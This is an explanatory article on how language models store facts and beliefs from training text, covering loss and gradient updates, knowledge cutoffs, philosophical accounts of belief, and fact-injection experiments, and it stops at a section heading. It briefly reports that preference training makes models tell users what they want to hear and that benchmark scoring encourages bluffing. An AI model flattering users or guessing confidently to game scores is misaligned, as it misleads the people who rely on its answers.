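# How language models come to hold beliefs from their training text, and why those beliefs are hard to correct

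## How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and computes, for every fragment that could follow, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A developer starts with a network of random numbers and adjusts them, over trillions of fragments of text, until the predictions become good. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes most of the power of modern AI to this process and writes that the many other techniques in use mostly make use of what it produces.

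A trained language model can name the capital of Mongolia or plan a week of meals around a nut allergy, much as if it held views about the world, although nobody typed those facts into it. Philosophers disagree about whether "belief" is the right word for what it holds. The way training works explains how the model acquires facts, how widely it applies them, and why they are hard to change afterwards.

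### Tokens and layers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a probability near zero. To produce a longer text, the software picks a token with a fairly high probability, adds it to the end of the prompt and repeats the computation.

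Most current language models are transformers, a design from 2017 in which each layer has two steps. First, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, the list of numbers at "Orleans" takes in information from "New", so it can represent the American city rather than the French one. Then a small feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), transforms the list at each position separately. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's list at the last position, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that list.

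A language model computes with weights and activations. The weights are the numbers inside the attention and MLP layers, which are set by training and stay the same whatever text comes in. The activations are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from a particular text and then discards. A fact that a model can produce without help from the prompt must somehow be stored in the weights, and when that fact affects an answer, it must also affect the activations. Researchers who try to overwrite a fact therefore change weights, often those of the MLP layers, while researchers who want to detect what a model treats as true examine activations.

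### The loss and the gradient step

Training needs a score for each prediction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the score with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The penalty is 0.22 if the probability is 0.8, 1.61 if it is 0.2, and 4.61 if it is 0.01. The average penalty over all the tokens in a text is the cross-entropy loss, which researchers also call log-perplexity.

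The penalty for a token also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) shows that, with logarithms to base 2, the penalty is the minimum number of bits needed to encode the token for someone who has the same model. "Chocolate" takes 2.32 bits at probability 0.2 and 0.32 bits at 0.8. A model that predicts a library well can therefore be used to store that library in less space, which is why Pachocki treats "predictor" and "compressor" as the same thing.

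The loss also determines how training changes the weights. The last stage of the network gives every token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Under the standard conversion, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is that token's probability minus 1. If the correct token is "chocolate", the slope is −0.8 when the model gave it a probability of 0.2, and −0.2 when the model gave it 0.8. Raising the score lowers the loss in both cases, but the upward push is four times as strong when the probability was 0.2. For every wrong token, the slope equals that token's probability, so training pushes down hardest on the scores of the most likely wrong tokens.

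An algorithm called backpropagation carries these slopes back through the layers and works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. Each weight then moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × slope)

Pretraining consists of a huge number of gradient steps. In one such step, a weight of 0.500 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.498. Each step adjusts weights that also serve countless other sentences, rather than storing a sentence in its own slot, so repetition strengthens an association and training on other text can weaken it. The same update rule applies to an encyclopaedia entry and a hoax, because it has no term for where a passage came from.

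OpenAI has published how far this process has lowered the loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, which it kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. If these are natural logarithms averaged over tokens, as Raschka describes, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the correct token. A loss of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI reports that a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47%. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since. Better prediction and greater ability have gone together, but predicting a company's code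 does not directly test whether a model's statements about the world are true.

### From pretraining to a chatbot

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first and longest stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, lists up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of more specialised text and another 50 to 100 billion to accustom the model to long documents. Post-training, which is everything after that, used 45 billion tokens according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), less than 1% of the pretraining figure. *OLMoTrace* (2025) records an even wider gap for the institute's earlier OLMo 2, with 4.575 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1.6 billion of post-training. Token counts are a crude guide to influence, since a small amount of late training can change a model's behaviour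 a great deal. But they make it likely that a model acquires most of its beliefs about history, geography or medicine during pretraining.

Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical notes or good answers to questions. The gradient step is the same as in pretraining. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so researchers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to add to them. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA's correction to that grid is the product of two thin grids, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, which together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the original. The product can change every weight in the large grid, but only in a restricted family of patterns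 (hence "low-rank").

In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model no longer has to match the next token in a human document. In the version that made chatbots popular, people rate the answers, and a second model usually learns to imitate their ratings. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that such methods make models better at telling users what they want to hear. Other versions score an answer by whether the code runs or the arithmetic is correct. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful and honest assistants. Raschka says that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. This is roughly right, but post-training changes the same weights,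 so it can alter what the model knows as well as how it behaves.

### The knowledge cutoff

The facts a model learns from its training text stop at a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, which developers publish. The cutoff is June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, and 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. Older models stay in use, so the gap between their cutoffs and the present grows. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026.

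A single cutoff date is a simplification. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimated a separate "effective" cutoff for each source in the training data and found that it often differs drastically from the reported one. A model with a 2023 cutoff may have learned from much older copies of some sources. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may also know about events from a few months after its stated cutoff, and that only the release date of a model with fixed weights gives a firm upper limit.

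A model's own answer is not a reliable guide to its training cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff dates developers give with the models' own answers and with dates estimated from tests of what the models know. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic gave January 2025, the model answered April 2024, and the tests showed two breaks in its knowledge, in February 2023 and December 2024. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, while Anthropic gave August 2023. The models' answers probably differ from the developer's dates partly because people keep writing about an event for years, so the last months before a cutoff are thinly covered. Text written before a model existed also cannot contain that model's cutoff, so the model has little to learn from when it predicts an answer.

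### Weights and context

A model's answer can draw on its context as well as its weights. The context is all the text the model receives at the moment of use: the developer's standing instructions, the earlier messages, any documents the user has pasted in and the results of any web search. GPT-6 Astra, for example, can search the web and accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. The context affects the activations but doesn't change the weights, so, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the model starts the next conversation in the same state as it started the last.

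Suppose someone asks a chatbot when the town library closes on Saturday. The library closed at five for ten years, and dozens of web pages from before the model's training cutoff gave that time. Last month it switched to two. Without a search, the model's weights make "five" the more likely answer. With a search, the library's new notice enters the context and makes "two" more likely, because attention can carry that information forward to the place where the model produces the answer. The weights and the notice both affect the prediction, and nothing in the design guarantees that the model will follow the newer source. Nor should the model always follow it, since a search might return a notice from a library of the same name in another county.

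Developers have to deal with such conflicts in practice. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. The training data of its later model Claude Opus 5 ended before these events. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced the notice about them that Anthropic placed in that model's standing instructions. In it, Anthropic gives the dates, states that Claude knows of the events "only from this notice", and directs the model to confirm them if a user asks and to look for newer information when it can search, since the notice may be out of date. A chatbot without such a notice may deny that a recent event happened, but as long as the notice stays in the context, the model can answer correctly about something its weights do not contain.

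### What training rewards

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text and does not directly reward truth. If a model's beliefs come to match reality, it is because accurate beliefs help it predict text or because later training rewards them.

Learning facts often helps a model predict text. A model that has picked up some geography will predict travel guides better than one that has not. But a great many documents complete "We only use ten percent of our" with "brains". The claim is false, yet a model that gives "brains" a high probability still has a low loss. Even an article debunking the myth may contain the sentence. When tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions from 2022, models repeated popular falsehoods of this sort. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes this as consistent with an objective that "carries no prior toward truth".

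Cleaning up the data would not fully solve this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove that a model can be expected to produce falsehoods even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their argument turns the model into a judge of statements. Mix true statements with plausible errors, half and half, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. Then

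rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text. For birthdays V/E is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the model cannot tell right dates from wrong ones, the first term is large and errors have to follow. A related bound makes this concrete: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always output "I don't know" would escape, but it would be a terrible predictor of text. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and asked for an answer only if it knew, three attempts produced three different wrong dates.

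Some sceptics hold that a system built for sequence prediction cannot really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a process selects for with how the resulting system works. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans still track the truth in some domains because doing so was useful. The reply seems right, but it shows only that a predictor could track truth, not how much any actual model does. Experiments have to settle that, probably subject by subject, since a model seems more likely to track the truth about geography than about a stranger's birthday.

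Later training could reward truth directly, but how well it does so depends on the scoring. Kalai and colleagues observe that most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a one in five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so developers who optimise for such tests encourage their models to bluff. How often models abstain still changes from one release to the next. Anthropic reports that, on factual questions without search, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars.

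## What would make stored information a belief

An encyclopaedia contains the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but nobody thinks the encyclopaedia believes it. A language model can also produce the fact, and it can use it, for instance when planning a school trip to watch parliament sit. Whether this makes the stored information a belief depends on what a belief is, and philosophers have no agreed theory of that, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes. Their theories point to different evidence, though, and researchers can look for some of it.

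### The sceptical argument

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) makes the best-known argument against belief in language models. It separates the bare model, which predicts the next token, from the chatbot that developers build around it. When someone asks which country lies south of Rwanda, the bare model computes which words are likely to follow that question in human writing. "Burundi" is both a likely continuation and the correct answer, but Shanahan argues that knowing which word tends to come next is different from knowing where Burundi is. A model can continue "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little", for example, without having learned a fact, because the phrase doesn't state one. In his view, a bare model contains knowledge only in the sense that an encyclopaedia does. He argues that a system with beliefs about the world must also be able to revise them in light of evidence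 from the world, and the bare model has nothing to check its words against.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, so understanding a sentence means recovering the intent behind it. They argue that a system that sees only the expressions cannot learn this relation. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two stranded English speakers, learns to predict their messages, then cuts the cable and poses as one of them. It can manage small talk, but it fails when the other speaker is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because it has never connected the word "stick" with actual sticks.

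Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, the bear question, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Chatbots now handle such requests far better, but many have also learned from images and human ratings, so they are not a clean test of what text alone can teach. Anyone who defines meaning as requiring communicative intent can also accept that the advice is good and still deny that the model means anything by it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) includes a related argument that if a model has any implicit beliefs, they are about correlations between tokens. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that models have the intentionality (roughly, mental states that are about something) that people attribute to them.

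Herrmann and Levinstein reply that the goal of training does not settle how a system reaches it. This reply works better against Shanahan's argument than against Bender and Koller's. Herrmann and Levinstein set communicative intent aside and ask only whether a model has states that track the truth and guide its output. Downes, Forber and Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, raise a different objection to the sceptic. They ask why someone who says that a model "just" predicts tokens would not say that it just multiplies numbers. People prefer to talk about tokens because of what training rewards, and Downes and colleagues think that similar reasoning supports describing models in terms that go a little beyond token prediction.

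In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) respond to the claim that next-token prediction makes belief superfluous in explaining what a model does. They argue that this is true only if the two explanations compete and next-token prediction is the better one, and they doubt both conditions. An account of someone's neurons does not show that she has no beliefs, so an account of a model's arithmetic need not show that the model has none. And "it predicts the next token" fits any output, so it doesn't help us forecast a particular one. If we say instead that the model believes Canberra is Australia's capital, we can expect it to say that foreign embassies are there.

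They concede that the sceptic's explanation may sometimes be right. For example, a model could simply have learned to report conscious experience from the many such reports in human writing. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is also common in human writing, so reciting it is weak evidence of belief. Using that fact to solve an unfamiliar problem is much better evidence.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the view that chatbots are merely token predictors and therefore cannot have beliefs. He asks when the word "belief" is appropriate. He thinks it most naturally applies to something that can check the facts for itself, and a simple chatbot cannot walk over to a pot to see whether it has water in it. Each added ability, such as taking in images, retrieving web pages, running code or controlling a robot, reduces the need for caution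 in using the word. By that standard, a chatbot that checks a library's website before giving the library's closing time is a better candidate for belief than the chatbots he wrote about in 2022.

### Four requirements for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning a pattern in the activations that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model then uses to work out its output. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money. Researchers can, however, read and alter every number in its network. They often search for a representation of truth with a truth probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. A candidate has to meet four requirements, each a matter of degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

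To count as accurate, the pattern should mark "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as false, and do as well on other facts that a competent model should have learned. Otherwise it could not help explain why the model answers so many questions correctly. The test has to use settled facts, because nobody can mark a model right or wrong on a question like free will. But settled facts have a lot in common besides being true. For example, they are easy to verify online, so a pattern that tracked ease of verification would also pass.

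Coherence means that the marks are consistent with each other. If the pattern gives the Canberra sentence a credence (a degree of belief between 0 and 1) of 0.95, it should give "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" 0.05. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" should get at most 0.05, because Australia has only one capital. "Australia's capital is Canberra" should also get 0.95, and "Canberra is the capital of Australia and Proust was French" should get at most 0.95. Researchers can run this test without knowing which sentences are true. Some early truth probes failed it on sentences containing the word "not". But a pattern that tracked what most Westerners believe could also pass.

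Uniformity requires the same pattern, read in the same way, to track truth about subjects as different as capitals, arithmetic and penguins. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth by a different mechanism in every subject would in some sense have beliefs, but learning how it represented truths about geography wouldn't help researchers find out what it believed about medicine. A model's failure on this test may therefore reflect the limits of the researchers' instruments as much as the model itself.

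The requirement that a system use its stored information most clearly separates a model from an encyclopaedia. Suppose a user asks which city to visit to watch Australia's parliament, and the model answers "Canberra". A researcher then alters the activations so that the pattern marks the Canberra sentence as false. If the model now sends the user to Sydney, it was relying on the pattern, but if its answer stays the same, the pattern was probably a by-product. Real cases are harder to interpret, because nobody knows how a model combines its beliefs with everything else that shapes its output. Even a model trying to deceive the user would need to know that Canberra was the right answer to avoid giving it.

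Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no representation of this kind, and they think talk of belief would then be much less helpful. They also leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time.

### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Many philosophers would decide whether a system has beliefs without examining its internal workings. Daniel Dennett described the intentional stance, in which we interpret something's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. On this approach, we are justified in attributing a belief to it when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason accordingly and, in some versions, to have certain experiences. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines both kinds of theory, along with theories that require internal representations, and finds that almost all of them allow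 language agents to have beliefs.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has adapted the dispositional view to language models. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) quotes the behavioural part of his criterion, which is that a model asked directly about a claim consistently outputs that claim or text in line with it. He calls this "belief*", with an asterisk because it leaves out conscious experience. A model has the belief* about Canberra only if it gives the same answer however people word the question. This is easy to test but rather undemanding, since a model could pass by reciting. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that a sufficiently loose version of Dennett's approach would count chess computers as believers.

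Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, devised a stricter test. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment scored higher. Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely something was, and 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet. Smolin and Wilder used some of the answers to infer a single degree of belief, z, and then used z to predict the others. For decisions, they assumed that

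logit(probability of acting) = a + b × logit(z), with b greater than 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and a and b are constants that they estimated for each prompt. The restriction on b matters. With a flexible enough formula, one number could encode any behaviour whatever, but here a stronger belief always has to make the matching action more likely.

For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Smaller models were much less predictable. Smolin and Wilder also presented the same choice in different ways. One version offered a bet that wins two points if an event happens and loses one if it does not, which is worth taking when the probability is above one third. Another simply told the model to act if the probability was above one third. A model with a stable belief should switch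 to acting at about the same probability in both versions. The strongest of the three models they compared came close to this, while weaker ones often required a higher probability to take the bet.

These results are good evidence that capable models have beliefs in Dennett's sense. They are weaker evidence on Schwitzgebel's question about Canberra, because the models judged cases described in the prompt rather than recalling facts from their weights. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still refuse to call the inferred number a belief.

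### Truth as a standard of correctness

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think that both approaches leave something out. Tracks in the snow carry information about deer, but the snow knows nothing about them. Even a state that represents the world need not be a belief. A man who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant can imagine that he is without making a mistake, but he is mistaken if he believes it. For Hofweber and colleagues, a belief is a state whose standard of correctness is truth.

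They argue that a model that has only been through pretraining has no such states. Its internal states serve to predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world would serve that purpose if it led to better predictions. When raters later reward truthful answers, training selects internal states partly for their contribution to truth, and those states may then become beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect. So might training it on text that people chose because it was true, but text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

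The argument also implies that a model ought to be consistent only if its states are supposed to be true. Truths can't contradict each other, so what Hofweber and colleagues call coherence norms apply to such states. A chatbot trained for truthfulness is therefore irrational if it contradicts itself, as a person would be. A pretrained model that contradicts itself is arational, meaning that these norms don't apply to it. Some people write that the capital of Australia is Sydney, so a pretrained model that sometimes continues a text that way is doing what its training rewards.

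Coherence norms also apply to degrees of belief, which Hofweber and colleagues define from the model's token probabilities. They ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the probability of a "yes", in any wording, with that of a "no":

credence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If a model assigns a probability of 0.72 to the various forms of "yes" and 0.08 to "no", with the rest going to evasive replies, its credence in the claim is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08), or 0.9. Its credence in the opposite claim should be 0.1. This method captures only the beliefs a model reveals, so it fails if the model can lie.

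Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they take to be true, so a model trained on their ratings might be answerable to the raters' opinions instead of the facts. Their account also makes belief depend on how a model was trained. Of two models with identical weights, one might have beliefs and the other none, because only one developer had chosen the training text for its truth. The two models would behave identically, so the account is a poor guide to what a model will do. It is more useful for deciding what counts as a mistake, which anyone correcting a model has to know.

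### Agent, simulator or database

Suppose a model answers "Canberra" in a geography quiz and "Sydney" in a story about an overconfident tourist. If the model is an agent with one set of beliefs, it is pretending when it writes the tourist's answer, as a novelist would be. Contradictions between its sincere answers would then be errors, and they should become rarer as models improve. Correcting one belief should also change related ones. An agent that learned that Australia had moved its capital to Melbourne, for example, would expect the embassies to move there too.

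A simulator has learned to continue text as any of its many authors would, and the quizmaster and the tourist are two of them. Contradictions between contexts are then normal and should depend on who seems to be speaking. A correction would change what some of the characters say. A present-day journalist would name Melbourne, while a character in a novel set in 1990 would still correctly name Canberra. Ward and colleagues found some support for this picture in models that are now old. In some contexts a model's truthfulness stayed steady through a conversation, but in others it matched the truthfulness of the model's earlier answers. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that beliefs are harder to attribute to models than to people or animals because context easily changes a model's beliefs, and because models readily respond to a description of a situation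 by playing a role.

If the model is a database, it holds separate entries, like Shanahan's encyclopaedia. Two entries can contradict each other indefinitely because nothing compares them, and the wording of a question determines which one the model gives. Overwriting an entry changes only the answers that draw on it. If the entry for Australia's capital is changed to Melbourne, the model will still say that parliament sits in Canberra.

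Smolin and Wilder ran another experiment relevant to the choice between agent and simulator. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Even so, answers given after one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict the decisions made after another. So the weights contribute a good deal that is common to all conversations, and each conversation adds its own conclusions. The conversation's share is presumably much smaller for a settled fact, such as Canberra being the capital of Australia, than for a guess about a werewolf.

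None of the three pictures seems to fit everything a model does. Capable models look most like agents when they make decisions within a single task, and most like simulators when a prompt suggests a character. Whether the database picture is right depends on whether changing one fact also changes the facts that follow from it, and experiments can test that directly.

### What "ingrained" adds

A stored fact is one that a model can produce from its weights without finding it in the context. An ingrained belief is a stored fact that the model also uses in reasoning and action, and that it tends to keep when someone challenges it.

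A fact is ingrained only if the model learned it in training. If a user pastes in an article about Canberra, the model may reason well from it, but that does not make the article's facts ingrained. An ingrained fact can come from any stage of training. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) point out in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* that a commitment from post-training could be as central to a model as one from pretraining.

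The model also has to use the fact across tasks, so a sentence it can only recite doesn't count as a belief. A model that believes Canberra is Australia's capital should name it in a quiz, plan a school trip to parliament there and notice the error in an essay that puts parliament in Sydney, all without being reminded of the fact.

Persistence is harder to define. Sokol and colleagues distinguish how certain a belief is from how central it is, meaning how many other beliefs would have to change along with it. People can be certain of a trivial fact and still give it up easily, but abandoning 2 + 2 = 4 would force them to revise the rest of their arithmetic. Sokol and colleagues expected a model with central beliefs to keep them even when it could not answer an argument against them. They tested five claims, including the shape of the Earth and the capital of Spain, on eight models available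 in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026. Over 20 turns, the researchers appealed to friendship, exploited earlier concessions and argued that a model cannot verify what it learned in training, but they offered no evidence against the claims.

Every model gave in to some form of persuasion. Some of the newer models resisted appeals to friendship that had worked on the older ones, but still yielded to arguments about the limits of their knowledge. The standard was strict, since a model failed at a given turn if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement in any one of five runs. Nobody tested people with the same script for comparison. A model may also have been humouring the user, and because a conversation does not alter the weights, the model would still tell the next user that the Earth is round. A claim that a model easily abandons in one conversation can therefore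 still be very durable across others. Researchers who implant new claims by training use the term "belief depth" for how far those claims behave like knowledge from pretraining, and they measure it partly by testing whether the claims withstand challenge.

On Shanahan's account, a system must also be able to revise its views in light of evidence to have beliefs at all. An ingrained belief that Canberra is Australia's capital should persist when a user keeps insisting that the capital is Sydney, but it should change if Australia actually moves its capital.

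## How repeated exposure writes facts into the weights

A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital has probably been trained on that fact thousands of times, in encyclopaedias, travel guides and quizzes, so nobody can tell which instance it learned from. To track how a model learns a fact, researchers therefore write about people, places or medicines that do not exist, add the text to the training data, and test the model as training goes on.

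In these experiments, each exposure to a fact slightly raises the probability the model assigns to it, and training on other text then reverses part of that increase. Whether the model retains the fact depends largely on how soon it appears again in the training text.

### What a single exposure does

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model, with 120 invented passages mixed into the data. One passage describes the reforms of the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Each gradient step used about 4 million tokens, so a passage was a tiny fraction of the text in that step. Forty passages appeared ten times word for word, 100 steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in varying words, and the remaining forty appeared once.

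Each passage came with 15 probes, 1,800 in total. A probe is a sentence with its final phrase missing, and the model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right phrase. For each passage, five probes copy sentences from it, five paraphrase those sentences, and five require the model to combine several of them.

Chang and colleagues call the rise in the score from one exposure its effectivity:

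effectivity = ℓ(peak) − ℓ(before)

Here ℓ(before) is the score just before the model trains on the passage, and ℓ(peak) is the highest score in the next 50 steps. The score peaks slightly after the exposure because the training algorithm spreads each batch's influence over several steps. If an exposure raises the probability of "Zorgon's leadership" from 1% to 1.5%, its effectivity is ln(0.015) − ln(0.01), or about 0.41.

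Scores jumped after every exposure, most on the copied sentences, less on the paraphrases, and least on the probes that combined several sentences. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. But a model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that long pretraining helps because it exposes the model to more facts more often, not because the model gets faster at learning them.

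### Forgetting, and facts that return too rarely

The scores began to fall as soon as the passages stopped appearing. To measure this, Chang and colleagues define retainability as the share of the total gain that survives t steps after the last peak:

retainability(t) = [ℓ(peak + t) − ℓ(start)] / [ℓ(peak) − ℓ(start)]

The starting score, ℓ(start), is the score before the model first saw the passage. Suppose the probability of a phrase was 1% at the start, 4% at the last peak and 2% later. The total gain was ln 4 and the remaining gain is ln 2, so retainability is 0.5. If retainability is zero, the model is no more likely to complete the sentence correctly than if it had never read the passage.

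Retainability fell along a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps:

change in retainability from t₁ to t₂ ≈ −a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

They call this a power law, but the line they fitted is logarithmic. Each time the elapsed training grows tenfold, a fact loses the same share of its original gain. That share, the decay constant a, was between 0.14 and 0.26 for the 7-billion-weight model. For one version of that model, trained on word-for-word repeats, a was 0.25 and the line reached zero after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The formula gives that version a retainability of 0.75 after 25 steps, 0.50 after 250 and 0.25 after 2,500.

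These numbers show why a model may never learn a rare fact. Suppose the right phrase starts with a probability of 0.1%, each exposure adds 0.2 to its score, and each addition fades separately along this curve. If a fact returns every 2,500 steps, its earlier exposures are 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and more steps old. They retain 25%, 17%, 13% and so on of their original effect, a total of 0.86 of one exposure. The table compares this fact with a more common one and a rarer one, each just before its next exposure.

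| Steps between exposures | Surviving effect, in exposures | Probability of the right phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.7 | 21% |
| 2,500 | 0.86 | 0.12% |
| 30,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The model forgets the rarest fact completely before each new exposure, so it would never learn that fact, however long training went on. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap between exposures at which a model can still accumulate a fact its learnability threshold. This is consistent with the bound that Kalai and colleagues derived for birthdays, in which the facts that appear only once in the training text determine a minimum error rate.

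The threshold is a rough estimate. Chang and colleagues trained for only 1,500 steps after the last injections, so the 25,000-step figure extrapolates well beyond their data. The estimate also depends on the training set-up. When they cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the model's retention of the injected facts reached zero after a few billion tokens. Real facts also appear alongside related text, which might slow forgetting. A model that continues to be trained on text about Martian politics, for example, might retain the fact about the Zorgon-Calidus government longer than one trained only on text about cookery.

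Repeating a passage word for word produced a larger immediate gain than repeating it in paraphrase, but that gain generally faded faster, and by the end of the run the two gains were similar.

### The plateau before the first facts

OLMo had read at least 170 billion tokens before Chang and colleagues gave it any invented facts. A model at the start of training can't yet use a fact in this way, because it has no mechanism for looking one up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) watched that mechanism form in small transformers trained from scratch on invented biographies. Each imaginary person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. To rule out recitation, the researchers tested what the models knew about each person using sentence patterns that the training text had never used for that person.

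The models learned in three phases. They first picked up general statistics, such as which cities are common birthplaces. With 100 equally common cities, a model at this stage would give each city a probability of 1% for every person. The loss then stopped falling for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. Finally, the models began to connect particular people with particular cities.

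Although the loss barely moved during the plateau, the models' attention layers were changing. To complete "James Frida Zhu is a native of", a trained model first combines the three parts of the name at the name's last token. The MLP layers then use the full name to look up what the weights store about the person, and a late attention layer selects the birthplace, "Shanghai", and carries it to the prediction. Until that attention layer has learned to do this, the correction for an error in predicting "Shanghai" goes mostly to irrelevant words in the sentence and hardly at all to the name, so the model learns slowly.

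Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model from scratch while forcing it to use attention patterns from an already trained one. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. This is good evidence that the lookup circuit was the bottleneck, at least for small models trained on very uniform text.

Having a few famous people in the data shortened the plateau, because the model could build its lookup circuit on them and then use it for everyone else. But the more training text the famous people took up, the less remained for learning about the others. Training worked best when it began with a small group and later switched to the whole population.

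### Confident wrong answers

Zucchet and colleagues also asked their models about people who appeared nowhere in the training data. During the plateau, the models gave sensible answers, treating each city as about as likely a birthplace as it is among people in general. Once they began to learn facts about individuals in the training data, they also began to give strangers specific birthplaces with unwarranted confidence. They were still less confident about strangers than about people in the training data, so their confidence gave some indication of which names were unfamiliar. The errors probably occur because a circuit that learns to turn names into cities will also turn an unfamiliar name into a city.

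### How much frequency explains

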